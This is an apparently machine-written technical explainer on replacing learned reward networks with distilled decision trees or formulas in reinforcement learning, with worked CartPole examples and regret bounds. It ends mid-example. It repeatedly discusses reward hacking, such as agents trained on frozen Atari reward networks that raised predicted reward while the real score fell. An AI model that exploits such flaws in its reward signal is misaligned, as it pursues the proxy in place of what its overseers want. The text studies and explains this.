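# Training agents on distilled surrogate rewards instead of the original reward network

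## The reward network, its surrogate and the gold reward

A distilled surrogate reward is a small, readable function, such as a decision tree or a short formula, that imitates a much larger neural network. The network is meant to score behaviour roughly as people would. Its scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. Nobody can read such a network and see what it rewards, so engineers may prefer to train the agent on the imitation, which they can inspect. But the surrogate adds a second approximation, because the network itself only approximates human judgement. The question is whether training on the surrogate leaves the agent with fewer mistakes to exploit or more.

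### States, actions and returns

In CartPole, a standard practice problem, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The *state* is the position of the cart, the angle of the pole and how fast both are moving at a given moment. Each push is an *action*. The *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in each state. After every step, a *reward function* returns a number. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) uses a version in which this number is 1 while the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright, and 0 otherwise.

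The agent's target is the *return*, the sum of rewards over a whole run. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks the later ones:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Write J(π, F) for the average discounted return of policy π under reward function F. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) also compute J by multiplying the reward for each state-action pair by the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it, then summing over all pairs. An error in F therefore affects J(π, F) only at the pairs π visits, and it counts on every visit. Training on F moves the agent towards policies with a high J(π, F), and the policy it ends up with is the *induced policy* of F.

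### Learning a reward from comparisons

CartPole's reward fits in one line, but the rewards for most tasks are harder to write. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip than the one an agent learned from about 900 human judgments, which took a person under an hour.

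The method behind that backflip comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one or calls a tie. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier psychological work which found that people compare things more easily and consistently than they score each one separately. A neural network, the *reward network* R, assigns a reward to every step of a clip, and training adjusts those rewards until they account for the choices people made.

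The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R(A) be the total reward that R gives to the steps of clip A. The model puts the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

Equal totals give clip A a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Chess Elo ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. Training fits R by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum, over all comparisons, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

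The formula uses only differences in reward, so comparisons can reveal only differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 to the reward of every step leaves the predictions for two clips of equal length unchanged. The sizes of the differences are also hard to recover. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that comparing a clip worth 10 with one worth 11 yields the same label as comparing it with one worth 100. The network can learn how these two cases differ only if it happens to see clips that fall in between. This matters because the agent adds rewards up, so it may correctly judge that one step is better than another and still misjudge how many small gains outweigh a large one.

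The *gold reward* G represents what people want. It scores the finished agent and stays hidden during training. On a real task nobody has G written down, which is why R is needed. Researchers therefore run most of their tests on problems that come with a score. They hide the score from the agent and often have a program use it to answer the comparisons. The score only approximates what a person wants. When Ibarz and colleagues used a human annotator for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down deaths, which the game score does not penalise, and the agent became passive.

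### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward on the training signal while doing worse on the gold reward. Ibarz and colleagues showed clear cases of it by freezing reward networks from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. In three of nine Atari games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents did much worse than agents whose network had kept learning from fresh comparisons. The frozen network's predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply. The researchers attributed the weakness to timing. Their networks matched the score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and in some games an agent can exploit rewards that arrive at slightly the wrong moment.

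Skalse and colleagues gave the idea its first formal definition. Applied to R and G, it makes the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π′, R) > J(π, R) and J(π′, G) < J(π, G).

Moving from π to π′ then raises R but lowers G. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, the only reward functions that cannot be hacked under this definition are constants and those that rank every policy exactly as G does. A reward network will almost never rank policies that way, and neither will a small tree. A surrogate is therefore very unlikely to be immune to hacking in this sense. It can only make bad policies harder for training to find, or less harmful once found.

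*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts behavior as hacking only if the training reward was also a reasonable stand-in to begin with and the gold return drops below some threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the threshold as an inequality. Hacking has occurred when J(π₁, G) < J(π₀, G), where π₁ is the best policy under R and π₀ is a reference policy, such as the agent's policy before this round of training. This version is more useful for comparing two training rewards because it measures the agent's performance on G against a baseline.

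### Why anyone would train on the surrogate

A *surrogate reward* S is a simpler function that imitates R, and *distillation* means fitting S to R's outputs. S may be a formula, a sum of a few features or, most often in this literature, a decision tree. A tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to each state, such as whether the pole leans less than 12 degrees, until the state reaches an end node, or *leaf*. In the simplest trees, every state in a leaf gets the same reward.

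Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, give reasons not to rely on simply training an agent on R and observing what it does. Training takes a lot of resources in complex environments. If the agent then performs badly, the result does not show whether the reward or the training is at fault. Good behaviour in one environment also does not guarantee that the same reward would produce good behaviour in another.

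Kalra and Brown's CartPole experiment shows on a small scale how reading a reward can reveal a flaw. They learned a tree with three tests and four leaves directly from comparisons, rather than distilling it from a network. When they plotted the tests, nearly all the sorting depended on the pole's angle, and no boundary kept the cart on its track. This was because random play tips the pole over long before the cart runs out of track, so the comparisons held almost no information about the track's edges. A neural network that they trained on the same comparisons had the same gap. Kalra and Brown could see the gap in the tree before any agent had trained on it, but they found it in the network only after training an agent and starting it near the edge.

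Bewley and colleagues could also check a larger tree line by line, again one learned directly from comparisons. It had 17 leaves and rewarded a simulated aircraft for chasing another. The tree had correctly learned that flying below an altitude of 50 is bad, but it had missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, as none of its tests used a distance below 43.3. An engineer who spots such an error could in principle change the number by hand, though Kalra and Brown leave the repair of faulty trees to future work. Trees also become harder to read as they grow. Kalra and Brown found a tree of depth four, which sorted images of the ten digits, hard to interpret.

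All this would also be possible if the agent kept training on R and S served only as a guide to it. But Jenner and Gleave observe that a simple model fitted to a reward function will usually not be equivalent to it. Someone reading S could therefore approve a rule that R does not follow, or miss a loophole that exists only in R. Training on S avoids this problem because the agent optimises the same function that someone inspected.

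That guarantee holds only while S stays unchanged after inspection, and Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking when the reward was fixed. When annotators kept supplying new comparisons, they could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared. Either the initial inspection must make up for the loss of that correction, or people must inspect S again after each change.

### Two hypotheses

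Suppose that G, R and S share a common scale. The error the agent faces when it trains on S then splits into two parts:

S − G = (S − R) + (R − G).

The first bracket is the surrogate's error in copying the network, and the second is the network's error about people. *Fidelity*, the usual measure of a surrogate's quality, is how closely S matches R on a given set of states, so it concerns only the first bracket. A surrogate with perfect fidelity everywhere would offer no protection, since it would copy every mistake in R. The swap can help only if S differs from R where R is wrong.

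The hopeful hypothesis is that simplifying the reward network tends to remove its errors. A large network fitted to a few thousand comparisons can pick up accidents of the data, including *spurious features*, which went along with good behaviour without making it good. A small tree has less room for them. In line with this, Bewley and colleagues cite a finding by Tien and colleagues that larger reward models run a greater risk of confusing correlates with causes. Averaging can also shrink narrow loopholes. Suppose a leaf covers a hundred equally common states, and R gives 0.2 to ninety-nine of them and, by mistake, 10 to the last. If the leaf gives every state the average, the reward for the last state falls to about 0.3, which is too little to be worth a detour.

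The rival hypothesis is that simplification adds errors of its own, and the same arithmetic supports it. Suppose the odd state is a real hazard and R is right to give it −10. The leaf now gives it about 0.1, which removes the penalty. Skalse and colleagues show how easily simplification can cause harm, using the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a simplified reward of 1 for each room does no harm. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the simplified reward still ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is now worth more than the other two rooms combined. They also show that a smooth hill-shaped reward and a step function that looks like a rough copy of it are hackable, and a tree that gives one reward per leaf is itself a step function.

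Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue more generally that any reward model compresses what people care about, so that different behaviours receive the same score. Strong optimisation then pushes the agent into whichever of those behaviours is easiest to produce. They discuss large language models and the step from G to R. If they are right, distillation should open further blind spots, because it would compress the reward a second time. This extends their argument, which they have not tested on surrogates.

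Both hypotheses can hold for the same surrogate, which may lose one exploit and gain another. Only the gold return can show which effect is larger. A direct test would train one agent on R and another on an S distilled from the same R, then score both on G.

### Three setups that look alike

Simple functions appear next to learned rewards in three different roles, and published results do not carry over freely from one to another.

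| Setup | What the simple function is fitted to | What the agent trains on | Errors that can reach the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate as explanation | R | R | those of R |
| Distilled surrogate reward | R | S | those S copies from R, and those S adds |
| Directly learned tree | people's comparisons | the tree | those of the tree |

According to Jenner and Gleave, Russell and Santos (2019) fitted a simple model to a whole reward function to estimate which features mattered. Their aim was explanation, so an error in the model would mislead its reader but not change the agent's behaviour. Jenner and Gleave also aim to explain rewards, but they don't use distillation. They rewrite a reward into a simpler one that provably ranks all policies in the same order, so the rewrite can neither introduce new errors nor remove old ones.

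Some reward trees are learned directly, without a reward network. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-structured Reward Functions*, learned theirs from both synthetic and human feedback. Bewley and colleagues, and Kalra and Brown, also learned trees directly. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists directly learned trees separately from trees that imitate a network, and warns that using a readable form of either kind can reduce performance.

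Most of the evidence on how agents behave under simple rewards comes from trees learned directly from people, not distilled from a network. It is good evidence on the second hypothesis, because a step function has the same steps whether its leaf values came from people or from a network. It is much weaker evidence on the first, because these trees had no network errors to remove.

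## How a surrogate reward is built and used in training

Kalra and Brown list distilling existing reward networks into trees as future work, and no control study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The procedure below therefore combines two related practices. Researchers regularly distil trained policies into trees and formulas, and a few have learned reward trees directly from comparisons. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a similar approach for language-model answers, with a reward model whose scores trace back to a small number of readable features, but that model learns from preference data rather than by imitating another network.

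In outline, distilling a reward and training on it looks like this:

```
X = states collected by running one or more policies
y = R(x) for every x in X
S = tree or formula fitted to the pairs (x, y)
S = prune(S), then compare S with R on held-back states
S = rescale(S), with the sign the task needs
π = agent trained with S(x) as its reward at every step
optional: add the states π visits to X and repeat
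```

If R also depends on the action or the next state, x includes those too. The second line requires no further human effort, because a trained network can score any number of states. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) recorded 100,000 decisions of trained drone policies to fit their trees. Bewley and colleagues, who learned reward trees directly, had 1,000 comparisons for each tree.

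### Choosing the states

S can only copy R on the states in X, so it depends largely on the policy that supplies those states. *ReShap* (2026), which distils game-playing policies, includes two extreme examples. One agent playing MsPacman and another playing RoadRunner each used a single action throughout the recorded play, so their trees had only one leaf, despite recordings of 173,506 and 278,159 samples. Such a tree matches its data perfectly but is no guide to how the agent would act in other states. Similarly, if a competent agent supplies all the states and R gives nearly all of them the same score, S will be close to constant.

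Random inputs avoid that problem. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) runs the neural policies of 243 simulated creatures on 1,024 random inputs each. One of the resulting formulas sends the creature towards the most grass, as long as there is enough grass for its age. Its output differed from the network's on only 3 of 512 random inputs. But random inputs include combinations that a living creature may never meet, so a small tree fitted to them can use its few leaves on states that don't matter.

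To collect states for comparing rewards, Bewley and colleagues ran a planning agent on the gold reward and randomly varied how thoroughly it searched for good actions. Some of the 200 flights for each task were nearly optimal, and others were barely better than random. They used these flights only for evaluation, but a distiller could collect states in the same way, with R in place of the gold reward.

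In policy distillation, a tree that imitates a policy makes small mistakes that lead it into states its training data did not cover, where it makes larger ones. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this with DAgger, a standard remedy that runs both the original agent and the current tree, adds the states they reach to the training data, and fits the tree again.

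This remedy takes more work for a reward, because a reward tree does not choose actions and so cannot be run on its own to collect states. Its errors matter in the states that an agent trained on S will visit, and that agent exists only after a full training run. The first S must therefore rely on states from other policies, such as those in the clips people compared or in the runs of an agent trained on R. The optional last line of the outline adds the missing states afterwards.

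### Fitting a regression tree

Suppose X contains six CartPole states, and R scores them as follows.

| Lean of the pole, in degrees | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of R | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A regression tree begins as a single leaf that predicts the mean of all the outputs, here 0.6. The squared differences between this mean and the six outputs add up to 0.80. The algorithm then tries a threshold midway between each pair of neighbouring input values, predicts the mean output on each side, and adds up the squared errors.

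| Threshold | Mean below | Mean above | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The algorithm chooses the threshold of 11. If there are more features, such as the cart's position, it searches the thresholds of every feature and keeps the best one. It then repeats the search inside each new leaf. This is variance splitting, the rule used in the widely used CART (classification and regression trees) algorithm.

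Splitting could continue until every state had its own leaf, so the algorithm needs a reason to stop. A pruning penalty α charges for each leaf, and the best tree is the one with the lowest value of

squared error + α × number of leaves.

Splitting the small angles at 4 degrees adds a third leaf and lowers the squared error from 0.05 to 0.01. With α = 0.05, the totals are 0.15 for two leaves and 0.16 for three, so the smaller tree is selected. With α = 0.02, they are 0.09 and 0.07, so the third leaf is kept. The value of α therefore determines whether S, like R, rewards the agent for straightening the pole from 9 degrees to 3.

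The mix of states in X also affects the values. Suppose a skilled policy supplies a hundred states with a lean of 1 degree and one state at each of the other angles. With the threshold still at 11, the mean of the lower leaf rises from 0.85 to 0.99, so a pole leaning 9 degrees receives 0.99 where R gave 0.7. If the policy never lets the pole pass 9 degrees, a threshold at 11 would not separate any of the states in X. A one-leaf tree fitted to the four small angles gives 0.85 to a pole leaning 15 degrees, although R gives it 0.1.

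### Fitting a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula instead of a set of thresholds. Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, used it on a network that sets how fast a computer sends data over a shared connection. They ran the network and stored its observations and actions. Their program then built random formulas from the observations and a list of operators, including addition, logarithms and comparisons such as x < y. It applied each formula to the stored observations and compared the results with the network's actions. It altered and trimmed the formulas over many rounds, and started again if none became good enough. To distil a reward, the program would instead compare each formula's output with R's score.

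Finding a formula is difficult because there are so many possible ones. *S-REINFORCE* (2023) describes the search space as exponentially large and the fitting process as taking more computation than training a neural network. Some methods search less randomly. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) explains how a neural network can learn to write a formula one symbol at a time, choosing each symbol based on those next to it in the formula's structure.

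A longer formula can nearly always fit better, so the search has to balance error against length. For the six CartPole states, the formula "0.6" has a squared error of 0.80, while "1.13 − 0.069 × lean" has about 0.06, almost as little as the two-leaf tree. Despite their similar errors, the tree and the second formula can give very different rewards. At a lean of 30 degrees, the tree gives 0.1 and the formula gives −0.94.

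*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) distils learned training algorithms into formulas with PySR, a symbolic-regression program that can select a formula by weighing accuracy against simplicity. Selecting the most accurate formula instead consistently produced better results in reinforcement learning. This may not hold for a reward network, because a shorter, less accurate formula might leave out the network's mistakes.

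Sharan and colleagues found that a single formula could not handle the full range of network conditions. They divided the conditions into groups, trained and distilled a separate agent for each, and added a small classifier to choose between the resulting formulas. A surrogate reward could likewise use a different formula for each region of states, which would make it a tree with a formula in every leaf.

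Readability does not settle the choice between trees and formulas. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* argues that even a tree with five splits is harder to follow than a compact formula, because a reader must trace each path. But *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) points out that people can find a larger tree easier to read than a smaller one if the larger tree's features are easier to understand.

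### Fidelity and size in practice

Distilled policies give some idea of how large a faithful tree can become. For a policy, fidelity is the share of states in which the tree chooses the same action as the network. Farooq and Iqbal reached 97.9 per cent fidelity on 20,000 held-out samples, but only after replacing the drones' raw observations, which gave 78.2 per cent, with features they had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. At a depth of 15, each drone's tree had about 1,800 leaves. Farooq and Iqbal did not expect anyone to read them all, and used a program to check the trees' safety properties. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, note that VIPER, a well-known distillation method, produces trees of 1,000 nodes. The policy trees they trained directly had about 50 nodes on average.

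If reward networks also need trees this large, the main argument for the swap is much weaker, because an engineer can't inspect 1,800 leaves as closely as the 17 in Bewley and colleagues' aircraft tree. A program could still search the larger tree for specific faults.

A large tree can also perform worse than the network it imitates. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* limits its distilled trees to a size of 1,024. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the network scored 8,898 and its tree 5,023. But on the spacecraft-landing task LunarLander, the tree outscored the network, 233 to 149.

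A model can closely match the original agent's actions and still score poorly. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a simple model of a MsPacman agent matched 82.9 per cent of its actions but played poorly, while a tree for RoadRunner matched only 54.7 per cent of the original agent's actions but outplayed it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore judges its depth-seven tree mainly by whether it can keep the agent balanced for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive test runs.

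A reward has no actions to match, so its fidelity must be measured in other ways, such as the average error per state or how often S and R agree on which of two clips is better. Bewley and colleagues used correlations to compare their directly learned trees with the gold reward in both ways, and found that the two measures were related, but not perfectly. Two trees can rank whole flights equally well but differ in how accurately they score single steps.

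### Sign, scale and the training loop

Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point of R, so S inherits an arbitrary one. The choice of zero point is harmless when every run lasts equally long, but it can reverse what the agent learns when runs can end early.

Suppose S gives an aircraft 0.2 for each step it circles and 0.6 for each step of a good approach. Circling for 20 steps earns 4, while landing after 5 steps earns 3, so the agent keeps circling. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step changes the totals to −16 for circling and −2 for landing, so the agent lands.

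Positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong a run, while negative rewards encourage it to end the run early. In the landing task of Bewley and colleagues, runs that ended early had generally gone well, so they kept all the tree's rewards at or below zero. CartPole needs positive rewards because a run ends early when the pole falls, and negative rewards could teach the agent to drop it at once. A task whose runs can end in either success or failure may need a separate reward for each ending.

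Ending runs early can also make a worthless surrogate look good. In the usual version of CartPole, where the run stops when the pole falls, a tree with a single leaf worth 1 would train an excellent agent, because longer runs earn more reward. Kalra and Brown removed the end signal because it would have leaked information about the gold reward. Every run lasted 200 steps, even if the pole had fallen.

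Bewley and colleagues rescaled the outputs of the neural network they compared with their trees, and the same method would work for S. They divided the outputs by their standard deviation over the collected data, then subtracted the lowest output to make the rewards positive or the highest to make them negative. A rescaled tree keeps the right sign everywhere because it can only return one of its leaf values, but a formula or a network may still give a reward with the wrong sign on a new state.

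Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which policy is best, but it changes their weight relative to other terms in the agent's objective, such as a bonus for exploring. Averaging also narrows the range of S. In the CartPole example, R runs from 0.1 to 1.0, while the two-leaf tree's output runs from 0.1 to 0.85. Rescaling can restore the range, but it cannot recover the differences between rewards that the tree averaged together.

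S then replaces R in the training loop, and the rest of the algorithm can stay the same. Bewley and colleagues used agents that plan ahead. At each step, the agent used a model of the aircraft to predict where different sequences of ten actions would lead, added up the tree's rewards along each predicted path, and took the first action of the best sequence it found. A planner like this applies S even to states the aircraft never reaches. On their formation-flying task, an agent that learned without such a model needed about 50,000 episodes to do as well as the planner did in 200, a large difference for anyone who wants to retrain after every change to S.

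Replacing R with S can also slow learning even when S rewards roughly the right behavior. R gives the CartPole agent slightly more reward for each improvement in the pole's angle, while the two-leaf tree gives no extra reward until the pole crosses 11 degrees. *GRACE* (2025) shows the same difficulty with rewards that a language model writes as code from demonstrations, without a reward network. On a long task that involved opening two doors, an agent got stuck even though its reward was correct. Adding rewards for progress solved the problem.

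### Trees grown directly from comparisons

A reward learned directly has no original network R to supply a target for each state. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore searches directly for reward formulas. Bewley and colleagues instead infer the reward from people's choices between whole flights, in four stages.

The method first estimates a return gᵢ for each flight i. It uses the same cross-entropy loss that trains a reward network, with gᵢ in place of the network's total for a clip, so flights that win comparisons more often tend to get higher estimates. It then shifts the estimates so that either the lowest or the highest is zero, which gives all the tree's rewards the same sign. Finally, it scales the estimates so that their standard deviation equals the average length of a flight.

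The second stage turns these returns into leaf rewards. If flight i lasts Tᵢ steps and spends nᵢ of them in a leaf, the reward of that leaf is

r = Σ nᵢ(gᵢ / Tᵢ) / Σ nᵢ.

If two flights of 20 steps have estimated returns of 40 and 10, their averages per step are 2 and 0.5. A leaf with three steps from the first flight and one from the second receives (3 × 2 + 0.5) / 4, or about 1.6.

This method spreads the credit for a flight evenly over all its steps, including the bad ones. One leaf in the aircraft-chasing tree contained a single step, from the eighth-best flight in the data. The leaf received that flight's high average even though the aircraft was more than 73 units from its target at that step and the ideal distance was 20. Distillation would not make this error, because R scores each step separately. But R also had to learn from whole clips which steps deserved the credit, and S copies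 any errors R made in doing so.

The next step is to grow the tree, which Bewley and Lecue originally did by variance splitting on the per-step averages. Bewley and colleagues also tried choosing the split that most reduces the preference error, the share of comparisons in which the tree ranks the wrong flight higher. In their tests, this rule usually led to better agents than variance splitting. Growth stops when no single split helps or the tree reaches 100 leaves. A distiller could use the same rule by ranking pairs of clips with R and splitting wherever this brings S's rankings closer to R's.

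In the last stage, the algorithm repeatedly removes the split whose removal does the least harm, until only the root remains. It then selects the tree from this series with the lowest sum of preference error and a penalty of 0.005 per leaf. Bewley and colleagues repeat the whole procedure after each new flight, rebuilding the tree from scratch because trees grown from earlier versions tended to keep their early mistakes.

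### Differentiable trees

Kalra and Brown replaced these separate stages with a tree that learns its splits and leaf values together, by the same gradual adjustment that trains a neural network. Ordinary thresholds make this impossible, since a tiny change in a threshold usually changes no output at all. Their tree therefore sends each state down both branches with different probabilities. At node i, the probability of going left is

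pᵢ(x) = σ(β(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ set the boundary, and β sets its sharpness. If the boundary is at a lean of 12 degrees and β = 1, the node sends a state with the pole at 11 degrees to the left branch with probability 0.73, and one with the pole at 13 degrees with probability 0.27. With β = 10, the node behaves almost like an ordinary threshold. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives P(ℓ | x), the probability that state x reaches leaf ℓ.

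The leaves come in two types. A *class leaf* learns a probability for each reward in a list that the engineer supplies, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. An *interpolation leaf* needs only a minimum and a maximum, and learns how to mix them. With limits of 0 and 3, a weight of two thirds on the maximum gives a reward of 2. Kalra and Brown trained trees with each type of leaf on images of the digits 0 to 3, using each digit's value as its gold reward. The most probable reward in every class leaf was either 0 or 3, never 1 or 2. The interpolation leaves produced rewards close to all four values.

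If v(ℓ) is the average reward of leaf ℓ under its learned probabilities, the *soft output* of the tree is

S(x) = Σ P(ℓ | x) v(ℓ), summed over all leaves.

The *hard output* uses only the leaf with the highest probability. That leaf returns its mixture if it is an interpolation leaf, or its most probable reward if it is a class leaf. In the one-boundary example, with rewards of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, a pole at 11 degrees has a soft reward of 0.73 and a hard reward of 1, and a pole at 13 degrees has a soft reward of 0.27 and a hard reward of 0.

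Kalra and Brown trained these trees on comparisons, with the same loss as a reward network. They also trained one on explicit reward labels for the digits, and found that learning from comparisons did not make the tree significantly less readable. Replacing those labels with R's outputs would turn their method into distillation. On two Atari games, though, some leaves were unreachable, so Kalra and Brown had to add a penalty that pushed each node to send states left and right about equally often.

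The soft output rewards the agent for gradual improvement near a boundary, which tends to help training. But it mixes every leaf into every reward, so an engineer can no longer trace a reward to a few yes-or-no decisions. If the engineer inspected the hard output while the agent trained on the soft one, the agent would be optimising a function that nobody had inspected. Marton and colleagues describe a similar problem in policies, where turning a soft tree into an ordinary one can sharply change its behaviour. Using the hard output for both training and inspection avoids this mismatch, but it seemed to hurt performance on the Atari games, possibly because the rewards became too sparse, as Kalra and Brown suggest.

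## How errors in the surrogate become losses for the policy

S will differ from R in some states, however carefully we fit it. A large error can be harmless if the agent never reaches the states where it occurs, or if it shifts every reward by the same amount. But an error in a single state can make the agent lose nearly all the reward it could have earned under R.

### A bound from the largest error

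Suppose S is within e of R in every state. Follow any policy, and its rewards under S and R differ by at most e at the first step, γe at the second, γ²e at the third and so on. Its two returns therefore differ by at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ).

This is part of the simulation lemma, a standard result on how errors in a model of an environment affect predicted returns. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma with a second term for errors in predicting where actions lead. Replacing R with S changes only the rewards, so the second term is zero here.

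Now let π_R be the best policy for R and π_S the best policy for S.

1. Under S, π_R earns at least J(π_R, R) − e/(1 − γ).
2. Under S, π_S earns at least as much as π_R, because it is the best policy for S.
3. Under R, π_S earns at least J(π_S, S) − e/(1 − γ).

Together these steps give

J(π_R, R) − J(π_S, R) ≤ 2e / (1 − γ).

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the factor of two in the same way. With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the agent can lose up to 20 in return. If R lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so an error of 0.1 per step can reduce the return by a fifth of that maximum. If training also leaves the agent δ short of the best return under S, the limit on the loss rises by δ.

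The loss can get this large. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms and then stays where it is. R gives 0.6 in the first room and 0.4 in the second, and S gives 0.5 in both. S is off by only 0.1 in each room, but an agent trained on it has no reason to prefer the first. If it settles in the second, it loses 0.2 at every step, or 20 in all.

The bound applies to trees, but e is the largest error over all states, and this tends to be large for trees. A tree's output jumps at each threshold, while a neural network's output changes continuously and is almost equal just either side of it. The tree must therefore be wrong by about half the jump or more on at least one side. The two-leaf CartPole tree drops from 0.85 to 0.10 at a lean of 11 degrees, so e is at least 0.375. The bound then allows a loss of 75 out of 100, even though the largest error on the six states used to fit the tree was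 0.15. A soft tree avoids the jump but can still be wrong elsewhere.

More leaves make the jumps smaller, but the number needed grows quickly as features are added. Suppose R is the average of four features, each between 0 and 1. To stay within 0.1 of R, each leaf can cover only states whose rewards span at most 0.2. Such a leaf fills at most 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, of the feature space, so the tree needs at least 625 leaves. With ten such features it needs almost ten million, although a one-line formula could express the same reward exactly.

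### Errors that do not change the ranking

The size of e means little without the range of R for comparison. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a tiny multiple of R and the same multiple of −R can be arbitrarily close, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. Conversely, adding 5 to every reward makes e equal to 5 but doesn't change how policies rank if all runs last equally long.

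Three kinds of change to a reward function leave the ranking of all policies intact. The first is multiplying it by a positive number. The second is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any score for states. Over an endless run, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can change. The third is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only in these ways.

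A distilled tree will hardly ever meet that condition, because its errors depend on where the thresholds fall and nothing makes them cancel along every path. STARC metrics measure how far a pair of reward functions falls short of it. They remove shaping and the harmless shifts between outcomes, divide each reward function by its size, and measure the remaining distance. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) calls a distance "sound" if it puts an upper limit on the worst regret that optimising one reward can cause under the other. STARC metrics give both this upper limit and a lower one.

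The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, all reachable, and the metric depends on how actions change the state. A tree on a finite grid of states meets these assumptions. The proofs don't cover CartPole's continuous states, but an engineer can still estimate the metric there. The metric is better than squared error for checking a surrogate, because squared error penalizes a harmless shift and may barely increase when there is a reversal.

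### Which states count

The pointwise bound assumes the worst error at every step. An exact expression is also available. Skalse and colleagues, in their work on reward hacking, show that any policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying the visits by 1 − γ therefore turns them into shares that add up to one. Write d_π(x) for the share of state x, with x including the action where the reward depends on it. Since a return is the sum of rewards times visits,

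J(π, R) − J(π, S) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × Σ d_π(x) (R(x) − S(x)).

The gap between the policy's returns under R and S is the average of R − S over the states it visits, divided by 1 − γ. This requires only that γ is below 1 and that both returns use the same visits, so it holds for hard trees, soft trees and formulas. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.5 changes the return by 1 if it occurs on 2 per cent of visits, and by 50 if it occurs on all of them.

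Applying the identity to both π_R and π_S gives the loss from the swap:

loss under R = (A + B) / (1 − γ) − C.

- A is the average of R − S over the states π_R visits. It is large when S underrates the states a good policy would use.
- B is the average of S − R over the states π_S visits. It is large when S overrates the states where the agent ends up.
- C is J(π_S, S) − J(π_R, S), the amount by which S prefers its own best policy. It is never negative.

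If the surrogate S overrates every state by the same amount, A and B cancel. Losses arise when S rates one part of the environment too highly relative to another.

*Projected Distillation* (2026) proves a related identity for models that produce answers one token at a time. The learner's shortfall exactly equals the value each choice gives up compared with the best available choice, summed over a run and averaged over the learner's own runs. The proof needs no correction for the difference between old and new data, because every average uses the learner's own states. Someone distilling a reward does not have these states until an agent has trained on S.

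### Why a low error on old data guarantees little

Suppose the surrogate S equals the original reward R everywhere except in one state that never appeared in the data. S gives that state 1.0 and R gives it 0. The best other state to stay in is worth 0.9 under both. Any test of S on that data will show zero error.

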